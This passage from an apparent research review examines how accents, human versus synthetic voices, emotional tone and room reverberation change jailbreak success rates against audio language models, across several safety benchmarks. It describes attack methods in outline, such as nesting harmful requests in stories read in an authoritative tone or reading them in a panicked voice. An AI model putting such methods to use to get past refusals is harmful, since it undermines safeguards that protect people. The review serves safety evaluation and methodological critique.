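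Two other results suggest that the mismatch between voice and language matters more than artificial sound in general. When Spanish and Portuguese voices from the same service read translated requests in their own languages, the success rates were 5.4% and 6.3%, compared with 14.1% and 15.7% when Spanish and Portuguese voices read in English. The comparison is loose, because the translated requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the English ones.

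Reverberation almost removed the gap between the groups. With the guitar response, the average success rate was 35.39% for the regional English voices and 34.74% for the foreign-language voices. The order within the foreign-language group also changed, with the Chinese voices highest (41.6%) and the Japanese voices lowest (30.8%). This fits the idea that the Japanese voices were already hard to follow, so blurring them further had less effect. The same pattern was stronger for Ultravox with the railway response, which cut its success rate for the Arabic voices from 19.1% to 4.8% but raised its average for the regional English voices from 2.0% to 19.4%.

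The 11.42% average also doesn't match the seven listed accents, which average 12.8%. According to its description, the dataset has eight foreign-language locales, and an eighth with a rate of about 1.7% would account for the difference. Each model's average implies an eighth rate of about 0.9% for DiVA and 3.8% for MERaLiON, close to their rates for the American English voice (1.0% and 4.9%). The team may have included American English in the foreign-language average by mistake. Removing it would slightly widen the gap between the groups but would not make them comparable.

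### Regional voices in JALMBench

*JALMBench* is better suited to measuring the effect of regional English voices, because it gives every voice the same requests and includes an American baseline. Its 246 harmful requests come from four public lists, with near-duplicates and harmless items removed. The benchmark has three parts: the plain requests, requests reworded by four text jailbreak methods and then read aloud, and clips made by four methods that attack through audio. The accent test uses only the plain requests.

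A Google text-to-speech voice with an American accent and no marked gender read each request, followed by British, Indian and Australian voices from the same service. Other tests used male and female American voices, three other text-to-speech programs, nine other languages and recordings of six people.

GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Two people checked 180 of these judgements, and a third settled disagreements. The final human labels matched GPT-4o's almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.97). The team also set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so a change in the success rate should reflect the clip rather than random sampling.

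The table gives the attack success rate for each voice, in percent. The last column shows the share of 455 spoken multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | American (default) | British | Indian | Australian | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 26.8 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 3.3 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4 | 28.5 | 32.5 | 26.4 | 52.5 |
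| SALMONN | 38.6 | 19.1 | 35.8 | 34.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 58.9 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 27.3 |
| DiVA | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 36.0 |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 87.0 |
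| Average | 22.1 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 40.3 |

On average, the British voice made no difference, the Australian voice added 1.7 points and the Indian voice added 2.4. (The benchmark's main results put the default average at 21.5%, because they list GLM-4-Voice at 19.5% instead of 26.4%.) The team calls the effect of accents minimal in one place, but elsewhere concludes that non-American accents tend to raise the success rate.

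Multi-AudioJail's results are similar if its foreign-language voices are excluded. Its regional English voices had an average success rate of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for its American voice. In both benchmarks, then, clean, regional text-to-speech voices changed the average success rate only slightly.

The averages don't show that some models' success rates changed a lot, in opposite directions. With the British voice, Spirit LM's rate rose by 12.6 points while SALMONN's fell by 19.5. Both models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing on the four-option multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they often failed to understand the question or to answer in the required form. The changes in their success rates may depend more on how well they understood the speech than on how they treat harmful requests. None of the three models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly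 changed by more than 2.8 points with any accent. For GPT-4o-Audio, the largest change was 0.4 points, or one request out of 246. But DiVA's success rate also barely changed, even though it answered only 36% of the questions correctly.

The test also compares accents using one voice each, so a difference between "British" and "American" could be a difference between two individual voices. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 7.3% with the default American voice to 15.4% with both the male and the female American voice, a bigger change than any of the three accents produced in the same model. Testing several voices for each accent would show how much the rate varies between voices with the same accent.

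### Accents in customer service calls

Accents may matter more in a long conversation, where the agent has to hear names and order numbers correctly. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated customers who phone a company to return goods, change a flight or sort out a phone plan. A language model writes the customer's words, and ElevenLabs software speaks them. A call normally succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information. The benchmark does not test whether agents refuse harmful requests.

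On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues replaced the two American callers with five meant to represent a range of accents, without adding the background noise and interruptions that they tested separately. The average success rate fell from 55% to 44%, a drop of 10 points before rounding. Google's agent lost 1 point (45% to 44%), OpenAI's lost 11 (71% to 60%) and xAI's lost 18 (48% to 30%). xAI's agent went from slightly ahead of Google's to well behind it.

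These drops can't be attributed to accent alone, because the written descriptions that shape the voices also set age, mood, pace and distance from the microphone. Any of these could affect how well an agent follows the call. The Bengali caller speaks slowly and is meant to sound far away, the Sichuanese caller speaks fast, and the French-speaking Senegalese caller is hurried and annoyed. The fifth caller is a white woman in her eighties whose description names no accent.

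The 18-point drop for xAI is especially uncertain. xAI's success rate was 30% with accents alone, but 39% when Ray and colleagues added noise and interruptions. Noise should not make an accented caller easier to understand, so some of the drop may be chance variation between runs. Ray and colleagues describe the accent results as "indicative rather than definitive" because the callers are text-to-speech voices.

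The results still give a reason to test accents on deployed voice agents, but they do not show how accents would affect safety. Agents often failed because they got a name or email address wrong, even after the caller had spelled it out. Such an error makes a product return fail, but in a safety test it could raise or lower the attack success rate.

### A comparison that would isolate synthesis

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the voice company Hume AI, tested speech recognisers on human speakers with a range of English accents. It grouped the speakers in several ways, including by whether English is a native, second or foreign language where they come from. Real accents, along with emotion, noise and overlapping conversation, exposed errors that the usual tests on clean speech miss. These errors matter for any transcribe-first system, but the results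 do not show whether a model refuses a harmful request that it has heard correctly.

JALMBench comes close to providing the missing safety comparison between natural and synthetic accents, because two of its six human speakers were Indian and it also includes an Indian text-to-speech voice. But it reports only the average for all six human speakers.

A paired design with accented people and text-to-speech voices of the same accent would isolate the effect of synthesis. Adding American speakers and American voices would also show whether synthetic speech captures the effect of the accent itself. If R is the attack success rate, the error in that effect is

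D = [R(Kenyan, synthetic) − R(American, synthetic)] − [R(Kenyan, human) − R(American, human)].

Suppose that attacks succeed 3% of the time with synthetic Kenyan voices and 2% with synthetic American voices, but 9% of the time with Kenyan speakers and 4% with American speakers. The accent adds 1 percentage point in the synthetic test but 5 among the speakers, so D is −4. The synthetic test underestimates the rate for Kenyan speakers by 6 points. Four of those points come from failing to reproduce the effect of the accent, and the other two are an error that also appears with the American voices.

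Each group would need several speakers or voices, since the Qwen2-Audio results show how much voices with the same accent can differ. The recordings should also match in loudness, background noise and microphone, or the comparison would also measure those differences. Researchers would again need to report how many requests each model understood, and they would need many clips, or models that fail fairly often. Ten successes in 400 requests give a measured rate of 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 4.5%, wide enough to hide most of the differences between regional voices in Multi-AudioJail.

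Cloning each speaker's voice would remove another difference, because the synthetic and human versions would share roughly the same age, pitch and vocal quality. But a clone may still soften the accent. Researchers could check for this before the safety test by measuring the vowels and consonants in both sets of recordings, as Leite and colleagues did for Brazilian Portuguese.

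## Harmful requests recorded by people

All of the accent tests above used synthetic voices. A few teams have asked people to read harmful requests aloud, and *JALMBench* compares such recordings with synthetic speech most directly.

### Six speakers in JALMBench

The JALMBench team recruited six PhD students, one man and one woman from each of three groups: Chinese, Indian and white American. The main text says they recorded a subset of the benchmark's 246 plain requests. The more detailed appendix says each student recorded all 246, for a total of 1,476 clips. The team calls the speakers "native-speaking" but does not describe their accents, microphones or rooms.

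The table compares the attack success rates for the default synthetic voice with the average for the six people, in percent.

| Model | Synthetic voice | Six people | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 57.5 | −1.4 |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5 | 40.7 | −0.8 |
| SALMONN | 38.6 | 33.5 | −5.1 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 26.9 | −0.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4 | 25.3 | −1.1 |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 21.0 | +0.3 |
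| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 16.8 | +2.2 |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0 | 12.8 | −0.2 |
| DiVA | 7.7 | 7.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 7.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7 | 5.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Average | 22.1 | 21.5 | −0.6 |

The results with the synthetic voice predicted the human results well. For seven of the twelve models, the rate changed by no more than 0.4 points, or one request out of 246, and the models rank in the same order in both columns. The main uncertainty is GLM-4-Voice, because the paper gives its synthetic rate as 19.5% elsewhere. With that figure, the two averages are equal, but GLM-4-Voice's rate is 5.8 points higher with human speech, which moves it from below SpeechGPT to above it.

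As with accents, the average difference is small, but individual models shifted in opposite directions. SALMONN's rate fell by 5.1 points with human speech, while VITA-1.5's rose by 2.2. SALMONN's fall amounts to 12 or 13 requests for a typical speaker. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 13 requests stopped succeeding and none started, but it could easily explain a similar net change if 36 stopped and 24 started. The team doesn't report which requests changed, so the results can't show whether the requests that succeed in synthetic speech are the same ones that succeed when people say them.

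The averages also don't show how rates varied between speakers. Qwen2-Audio's 7.2% could mean that every speaker had a rate of about 7%, or that four had 3% and two had nearly 16%. The wider spread is plausible because switching between synthetic American voices doubled this model's rate.

Spirit LM's results are weak evidence that synthetic accents may exaggerate the effect of real ones. Its rate was 38.6% with the synthetic Indian voice but averaged 26.9% for the six people. If the two Indian speakers had matched the synthetic Indian voice, the other four would have averaged only 21%, well below the default voice's 27.2%. Another possible explanation is that the Indian speakers had milder accents than the synthetic voice, or accents that the model handled better. Separate results for each speaker would settle this.

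### Tone of voice in human recordings

JALMBench's speakers read plain requests. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that hides a harmful request inside a story with several layers and delivers the story in a persuasive tone. With synthetic speech and the 520 AdvBench requests, an authoritative tone raised the attack success rate from 48.1% to 53.7% for GPT-4o and from 84.0% to 87.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

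To check whether the effect depended on synthetic speech, the team randomly selected 20 of the requests and had people record them in the same story format. They do not report the number of speakers or the recording conditions. The table gives the number of successes out of 20, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

| Model | In writing | Plain reading | Authoritative reading |
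|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 9 (26–66%) | 11 (34–74%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | 12 (39–78%) | 14 (48–85%) |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is "not an artifact of synthetic speech generation". The results are compatible with that conclusion but give it little support, because the intervals for plain and authoritative readings overlap almost entirely and each model's gain is only two requests.

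Because both readings used the same requests, the fairer test is to count the requests that changed from failure to success or the reverse. In the case most favourable to the team, only two changed, both towards success. Two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Passing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would take at least six changes, all in one direction. In the larger synthetic test, the authoritative tone added about 4 to 6 percentage points, or roughly one request in 20, so this check was too small to detect an effect of that size.

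The check also provides little evidence on whether human speech lowers the success rate overall. Gemini's rate for plain speech was 84% in the main synthetic test and 60% with the human recordings, but its rate for written requests also fell, from 86% to 60%, which a human voice can't explain. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the small sample, but a small sample makes an estimate less precise without pushing it downwards. If the true rate were 86%, fewer than 1 in 200 random samples of 20 requests would have 12 or fewer successes. Something else probably changed between the two tests, such as the version of the model.

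*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) provides stronger evidence that tone matters in human speech. Qian and Li varied the delivery of each request but not its words. Against Qwen2-Audio, a neutral synthetic voice succeeded with 4 of 95 requests, and the same voice in a panicked tone succeeded with 38 (40%). In a pilot with human speech, three native or accented English speakers each recorded the same 20 requests. Of the panicked readings, 25 of 60 succeeded (42%), compared with 19 of 60 commanding ones (32%).

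Qian and Li warn that the 60 recordings are not independent, because a request that succeeds for one speaker is more likely to succeed for the others. When each request has three recordings, the equivalent number of independent recordings is roughly

60 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same request. If ρ is 0, all 60 count and the 95% interval for the panicked readings is 30% to 54%. If ρ is 1, the second and third speakers add nothing, and the interval widens to between 23% and 63%. Even that lower limit is far above the 4% for the neutral synthetic voice. The 20 requests may have been easier than average, however, so the proper comparison is with calm readings of the same requests by the same people. The formula also ignores the differences between speakers, which three people can't represent well.

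Human recordings may matter more for emotional speech than for plain readings, because text-to-speech conveys emotion less well. *MULTIVOX* (Selvakumar, Seth and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of harmless questions, compared recordings by professional voice actors with synthetic versions. Ten listeners rated how well 100 samples conveyed the intended quality, such as an emotion. The actors scored 4.6, while the text-to-speech programs ElevenLabs and CosyVoice scored 3.1 and 2.4. A test that uses a synthetic "panicked" voice may therefore measure the effect of an unconvincing imitation. Real panic may also sound different from an actor's performance.

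### Fifty-two speakers in five languages

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used many more speakers. Fifty-two researchers from seven institutions recorded harmful or stereotyped statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Of the 18 who recorded in English, 13 had a different first language. Everyone recorded through a web page, so the devices and rooms probably varied, but the team did not test the effect of either separately.

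Each request combined speech and writing. For example, a recording of someone saying that women are less logical than men might be paired with a written question about whether that was true. Savoldi and colleagues chose this format because models often misunderstand requests that are entirely spoken. They also labelled harmless answers to misheard requests as "safe by accident" instead of counting them as refusals. Across all the tests with audio, 9.9% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 were safe by accident and 1.1% were unsafe. For Voxtral, an open model, 0.8% were safe by accident and 21.9% were unsafe.

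Models gave more unsafe or borderline answers when a person spoke the harmful part than when the whole request was in writing. After adjusting for differences between models, languages and types of request, the odds of such an answer were 0.38 times as high in writing as in speech. Safety training can therefore be less effective for human speech, as well as for synthetic speech, than for text. The recordings had no synthetic versions, so this comparison can't show how well text-to-speech would have predicted the results.

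The English recordings provide some evidence on accents. The difference between answers to native and non-native speakers was negligible or not statistically significant for five of the eight models, and small for Gemma 4 and Voxtral. It was largest for GPT-Realtime-2, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.35. This is the chance that a random answer to a non-native speaker is worse than one to a native speaker, minus the chance of the reverse. An accidentally safe answer counts as worse than a refusal on this scale, and accidentally safe answers were more common for non-native speakers. The difference therefore seems to reflect GPT-Realtime-2 understanding non-native speakers less well, rather than giving them more harmful answers.

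Savoldi and colleagues contrast this with the strong accent effects that Roh and colleagues found using synthetic voices. Those effects came mainly from foreign-language voices. Real non-native speakers had a much smaller effect in RedVox, which suggests that foreign-language voices imitate them poorly. The comparison is indirect, because the models and requests differed and the RedVox speakers were proficient in English. Each English speaker also recorded different requests, which could have hidden or mimicked an accent effect.

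### Spontaneous speech and real rooms

The four safety tests cover few of the conditions in which people use voice assistants.

| Test | Speakers | Accents in English | Recording place | Same requests in synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JALMBench* | 6 | Chinese, Indian and white American speakers; accents not described | Not stated | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported for the 20 requests alone |
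| Qian and Li | 3 | Native or accented | Not stated | Drawn from a similar set |
| Savoldi and colleagues | 52 | 5 native and 13 non-native speakers | Chosen by each speaker | No |

All four used recordings of people reading from scripts. When people make up a request as they speak, they may pause, restart a sentence or add details that clarify its purpose. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a benchmark for models that check conversations for unsafe content, lists hesitations, interruptions, overlapping speech and channel noise among the features that synthetic speech tends to lack. Scripted human recordings also lack most of these features.

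*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026), a study of attacks on voice agents for banking, IT support and deliveries, comes closest to testing spontaneous speech. Three people held live conversations of up to ten turns with the agents and tried to make them break their rules. They got past identity checks more often than an automated attacker using text-to-speech, but the results for other kinds of attack were mixed. People can choose different words and change tactics, so their advantage can't be attributed to their voices. Li and colleagues describe the comparison as limited in scale.

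The most important missing condition is a person speaking in a reverberant room, some distance from the microphone. Tests of distance usually rely on over-the-air playback. *AudioJailbreak* (2025), for example, placed loudspeakers one to two metres from the microphone. Playback can reproduce the room's reflections but not the way people adapt their speech to the room. People talking across a room tend to speak louder and stretch their vowels.

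Results from separate tests of human speech and reverberation can't simply be added together, because reverberation may affect human and synthetic speech differently. It might blur hesitant or quiet human speech more than a clear synthetic voice, or it might do less harm to someone who is speaking up. The increase in success rates that Roh and colleagues found when they added reverberation to synthetic speech could therefore be larger or smaller than the increase for human speech.

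JALMBench's existing clips could begin to fill this gap. Applying room impulse responses to both the human and the synthetic clips would show whether simulated reverberation affects them equally. A smaller set of new recordings in real rooms could then test the effects of distance and of how people adapt their speech.

### Consent and release

The JALMBench speakers gave informed consent, and the team submitted its plan to an ethics board before the study. The team published the synthetic clips but promised not to release the human recordings in any form. Withholding the recordings protects the speakers, but other researchers can't examine the six voices separately or use them to test newer models.

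The RedVox team asked participants why releasing such recordings is difficult. Of those who answered, 61.5% said they would be uncomfortable or very uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. Releasing harmful text bothered them much less. More than half said speaking the words made them feel more personally responsible than writing them, and another 23.1% said it probably did. Most also feared, or probably feared, that someone could identify their voice and connect it to the content. Some had trouble finding a private place to record.

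These participants were unpaid volunteers who worked on speech or AI safety and understood the purpose of the recordings. Members of the public might be more reluctant to record harmful requests. A test that relies on researchers and students also leaves out many voice assistant users, including children and most older people.

Savoldi and colleagues treated the recordings as personal data under European privacy law. Participants could skip any request and take part without agreeing to release their recordings. Half agreed to release them, leaving 26 voices in the public set, which researchers must apply to use. Participants can withdraw later, which may shrink the set and make older scores harder to compare with newer ones.

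The eight models ranked almost the same by share of safe answers in the full set and in the public set, which has half the voices (rank correlation 0.98). The mix of safe, borderline and unsafe answers changed slightly, most clearly in Spanish, where only three of eight speakers agreed to release their recordings. A partial release can therefore be enough to compare models overall, but three voices are too few to represent the speakers of a language.

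With voice cloning, nobody has to say harmful sentences. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) uses CosyVoice 3 to generate harmful requests from a pool of real reference voices, which gives a wider range of speakers than a few stock voices. But the clips are still synthetic, and the donors' voices are attached to words they never said, so their consent matters here too.

Nearly half of the RedVox respondents wanted software that disguises their voices. Such software can keep the timing and hesitations of a human recording, but it changes the sound that a direct model receives. Researchers would need to run the safety test on both the original and disguised recordings before relying on the disguised ones.

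Another option is to keep the recordings private and let developers submit their models for testing. Savoldi and colleagues say this would have protected privacy better and let them use all 52 voices, but they lacked the long-term funding to run such a service.

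## Simulated rooms compared with real rooms

Recording people in many rooms is slow, so researchers who study how reverberation affects jailbreaks usually simulate rooms with software. Speech recognition researchers have long compared simulated rooms with real ones. A careful simulation can give nearly the same results as a real room, but a crude one can make speech much easier or harder to recognise. A few security teams have also played attack audio through loudspeakers in real rooms, which shows how well the attacks work after the sound has travelled through the air.

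### How a room changes speech

When someone speaks in a room, the microphone first picks up the direct sound, which travels straight from the mouth. Early reflections, which have bounced once or twice off a wall, the floor or a table, arrive over roughly the next 50 milliseconds and mostly make speech sound louder. Later reflections arrive so close together that they merge into a smoothly fading tail. The tail does more harm because it is still fading when the next speech sounds arrive.

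A room impulse response contains all three parts for one speaker position and one microphone position. Convolution applies the response to a clean recording by adding together delayed and scaled copies of the recording. For example, a recording might contain a loud vowel of strength 4, followed by a soft consonant of strength 2 and then silence. If the response is (1, 0.5, 0.25), each sound arrives at full strength, then at half strength one step later and at a quarter strength two steps later.

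| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vowel and its reflections | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Consonant and its reflections | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total at the microphone | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the clean speech, the consonant is half as strong as the vowel. At the microphone, the sound is equally strong during both, because half of what arrives during the consonant is left over from the vowel. Sound also fills the silence. A real response has thousands of values, some of them negative, so overlapping copies can also weaken each other.

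In a room with a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds, reverberation fades by 60 decibels in 0.6 seconds, and so by 20 decibels in 0.2 seconds, roughly the length of a syllable. A drop of 20 decibels leaves a tenth of the original amplitude. Weak consonants such as "f" can be about that much quieter than a loud vowel, so the reverberation from one syllable can hide part of the next.

Reverberation time alone does not determine how badly a room blurs speech, because distance matters as well. The direct sound gets weaker as the speaker moves away, while the reverberation is about equally strong throughout the room. A standard approximation for the distance in metres at which the two are equal is

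0.057 × √(V / T),

where V is the room's volume in cubic metres and T its reverberation time in seconds. In a room of 80 cubic metres with a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds, this distance is about 0.66 metres. For a phone 30 centimetres from the speaker's mouth, the direct sound is about 7 decibels stronger than the reverberation. For a smart speaker three metres away, it is about 13 decibels weaker. Both recordings come from a "0.6-second room", but the second is much harder to understand.

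### Measured and computed responses

To measure a room's response, researchers play a known sound through a loudspeaker, usually a tone that sweeps from low to high, and work out from the recording how the room changed it. *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset* (Szöke, Skácel and colleagues, 2018) describes BUT ReverbDB, a collection of these measurements from eight rooms. Each room had 31 microphones, some of them in drawers and waste bins. The reverberation time was 1.85 seconds on a staircase, but 0.59 in a hotel room and between 0.61 and 0.78 in three offices, so 0.6 seconds is ordinary for a small furnished room.

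Computing a response takes less work than measuring one in a real room. The most common technique, the image method, treats each wall as a mirror, so a reflection is modelled as sound from a second speaker behind the wall. The software calculates the reflection's delay and strength from the distance it travels. If the direct path is two metres long and the path via a wall is five, the reflection arrives about 9 milliseconds after the direct sound, with 40% of its amplitude, less whatever the wall absorbs. The software repeats the calculation for reflections of reflections to build up the whole response.

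The usual version of the image method assumes an empty, box-shaped room with smooth walls. *Improving Reverberant Speech Training Using Diffuse Acoustic Simulation* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that real walls and furniture also scatter sound in many directions, and that this scattered sound makes up much of the late tail. Ray tracing can include it by following large numbers of random paths through the room. Both techniques assume that sound travels in straight lines, which is inaccurate at low frequencies. A 100-hertz tone, for example, has a wavelength of about 3.4 metres and bends around a sofa. Wave-based simulation models this bending by solving the equations for sound pressure throughout the room, but it needs far more computing power.

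Even a perfectly measured response describes a room in which nothing changes. A single response leaves out several things that affect real recordings:

- People turn their heads and walk around while they talk, and each movement changes the response.
- Real rooms contain background noise, such as traffic, a television or other people talking.
- Phones and smart speakers often suppress noise, cancel echoes and adjust the volume before the model receives the sound. These processes react to what the microphone picks up, so a fixed response can't reproduce them.
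- People raise their voices in noisy rooms or when they are far from the device.

Convolution works well when nothing moves and a loudspeaker replaces the person speaking. *HIDVAS* (2026), a collection of recordings made with hearing instruments, compared audio recorded in a room with the same audio convolved with the measured impulse response, and found that the response adequately modeled the path from the loudspeaker to the microphones.

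### Recognising speech in real and simulated rooms

The most useful comparison for voice assistants comes from *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo, 2017). Four Americans read 272 newspaper sentences from a tablet in a real living room, standing or sitting in various positions. The room had a reverberation time of about 0.75 seconds and a microphone on the ceiling. The same people read the same sentences in a recording studio, and the team simulated the living room by convolving the studio recordings with impulse responses measured at each speaker's position.

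The best of six recognisers had a word error rate of 3.7% on speech recorded close to the microphone in the studio, 12.0% on the real living-room speech and 13.2% on the simulated version. The rate was 15.3% with responses from the image method, even though the team had matched the room's dimensions, reverberation time and positions, and had allowed for the way a mouth directs sound forwards. Both simulations therefore made speech somewhat harder to recognise than it was in the real room, and the image method had the larger effect.

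Real and simulated speech gave similar results across six recognisers of very different quality. From the weakest recogniser to the strongest, the error rate fell from 62.2% to 12.0% on real speech and from 64.7% to 13.2% on speech simulated with measured responses, and the recognisers ranked in the same order on both. Ravanelli and colleagues point out that some of the remaining difference may come from the speakers, who inevitably read the sentences differently the second time. The speakers may, for example, have spoken more clearly in the living room, which a simulation based on studio speech would not reproduce.

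Szöke and colleagues removed that difference by playing 92 minutes of clean Czech speech through a loudspeaker in two offices and recording it with their microphones. They compared a recogniser's word accuracy on these recordings with its accuracy on simulated versions, testing each simulation with and without noise recorded by the same microphone in the same room. The table shows accuracy on the simulated speech minus accuracy on the real recordings, in percentage points. A positive number means that the simulation was too easy.

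| Microphone position | Image method | Measured response | Image method with room noise | Measured response with room noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, facing the loudspeaker | +1.6 | +4.0 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| Partly hidden on a shelf | +19.8 | +13.0 | +13.0 | +0.2 |
| Inside a drawer | +21.5 | +11.9 | +14.8 | +2.2 |

For microphones in the open or on a shelf, simulations using measured impulse responses and matching noise gave almost exactly the same accuracy as the real room. Without the noise, they overestimated accuracy by 4 to 13 points. A benchmark that adds reverberation but no noise to clean speech could therefore misjudge accuracy in a real room, even with a perfect impulse response.

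For microphones in the open, the image method is nearly as accurate as measured responses only on average. Its average error was 1.3 points because large errors at individual microphones cancelled out. The standard deviation across microphones was 6.4 points, compared with 0.5 for the measured responses. A researcher who uses many image-method responses may get the average about right, but one who uses a single response could easily be several points off. The direction of the error is also hard to predict, since the image method made speech too hard to recognise in the living room and far too easy with hidden microphones. No single correction would fix both.

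### Simulated rooms for training

Many other comparisons concern training data. Developers add simulated reverberation to clean recordings to train a recogniser to handle reverberation, then test it in real rooms. Bezzam, Scheibler and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on More Realistic Room Simulation for Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, trained detectors for the wake phrase "Hey Snips" and tested them on speech played three metres from a microphone in an office. At a setting that allowed three false alarms a day, detectors trained with the basic image method missed 55.1% more wake phrases than those trained with measured room responses. If the better detector missed 4%, for example, the worse one would miss about 6%.

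Adding published data on how wall and floor materials absorb sound closed this gap for the image method. But the same data made ray tracing worse, from 18.0% behind measured responses to 52.2% behind. Bezzam and colleagues suspect that their guess at how much the walls scatter sound was poor, since nobody had measured it. More detailed physics helps only if the information about the room is accurate.

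Errors in simulated rooms affect training and testing differently, so a 55.1% deficit in training does not mean that a test using the image method would be wrong by 55.1%. During training, a recogniser needs exposure to a wide range of distortions, and slight errors in each simulated room matter little. In a test, the amount of distortion directly affects the score. Speech recognition results from Tang and colleagues show how little such errors can matter in training. On real recordings of 48 people in five rooms, a Chinese recogniser trained only on clean speech got 31.2% of characters right. Adding image-method reverberation and noise to the training data raised this to 60.0%, and replacing the image method with ray tracing raised it to 61.5%, so the cruder simulation achieved about 95% of the total gain.

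More recently, Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and measured test data in *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*. They measured 72 responses in a laboratory and a studio, then recreated the same rooms with three kinds of simulation. They tested two programs that remove reverberation from speech and one that estimates how far away a speaker is. For each program, they checked whether responses that gave good or bad results when measured also did so when simulated.

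The correlation between measured and simulated results was 0.73 to 0.92 for wave-based simulation, depending on the program and the score. It was 0.57 to 0.77 for one ray-based technique and 0.10 to 0.56 for another. The weaker ray-based technique also used a simplified description of the loudspeaker, so ray tracing may not be the only reason for its low correlations. Götz and colleagues work for Treble Technologies, whose software they used for the wave-based simulations. They did not test speech recognition, but their results suggest that a simulated room with the right size and reverberation time can still give misleading results for particular positions in the room.

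All of these studies measured speech recognition or sound processing, not refusals. In tests of a transcribe-first system, a simulated room can replace a real one if it produces the same transcripts. For a direct model, researchers would have to compare the harmful answers it gives in real and simulated rooms.

### The "room" condition in Multi-AudioJail

Multi-AudioJail's results for an ordinary room with a 0.6-second reverberation time depend heavily on whether its room response accurately represents such a room. With this response, Roh and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 0.377 on American English, or more than one error for every three words. Published results suggest that this rate is too high for a room of that kind.

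The closest comparison, *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026), uses the same recogniser. It tested five versions of Whisper on 1,600 samples, each with a clean and a reverberant version of the same audiobook sentence. The reverberant versions were made with room responses that Goswami describes as real, which vary in reverberation time and in the ratio of direct to reverberant sound. Reverberation added 2.31 percentage points to the word error rate of Whisper large-v3. Even for the smallest model, Whisper tiny, it added only 15.50 points.

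The increase was far larger in Multi-AudioJail. Whisper's error rate on the same English voice was 9.2% with the whisper filter, and presumably no higher for unedited speech. The room response therefore added at least 28 percentage points, about twelve times the average increase that Goswami found for the same version of Whisper. This was also more than the rise from 3.7% to 12.0% in the living-room test, which had a longer reverberation time, a ceiling microphone and a much older recogniser.

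A recogniser trained without reverberation can have a high error rate in real rooms. In *Low-Frequency Compensated Synthetic Impulse Responses for Improved Far-Field Speech Recognition*, Tang, Meng and Manocha (2019) tested recognisers on speech convolved with measured responses from BUT ReverbDB, with room noise added. A recogniser trained only on clean speech had a word error rate of 74.0%, compared with 15.6% after training with simulated rooms and 11.8% after training with measured ones. But Whisper was trained on many varied recordings, and Goswami's results show that its large version handles most reverberation well.

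The test sentences are unlikely to explain the difference. Commands from AdvBench may be harder to transcribe than audiobook sentences, but Whisper got only about 9% of the same words wrong when the whisper filter muffled them. A more likely explanation is that the room response is harsher than its description suggests. It may represent a microphone far from the speaker, where reverberation drowns out the direct sound. A technical mistake could have the same effect. If software applies a response recorded at 48,000 samples per second to a clip recorded at 16,000 without converting it, the response becomes three times as long, so 0.6 seconds of reverberation would become 1.8. A few very inaccurate transcripts could also have raised the average, as may have happened with the Kenyan clips.

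Researchers could check this without running any jailbreaks by applying the same room response to a standard set of audiobook recordings and transcribing them with Whisper. An error rate near 5% would suggest a problem with the Multi-AudioJail clips, while one near 40% would show that the room response itself is unusually harsh. Until someone runs this check, the condition is best treated as a test of badly blurred speech, and its jailbreak success rate of 27.7% is a poor estimate for a typical living room.

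### Attack audio played through loudspeakers

Over-the-air playback captures a room's actual reflections and noise, along with the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone. Most playback tests use audio that software has altered to make an attack succeed, so they differ from tests of ordinary spoken requests.

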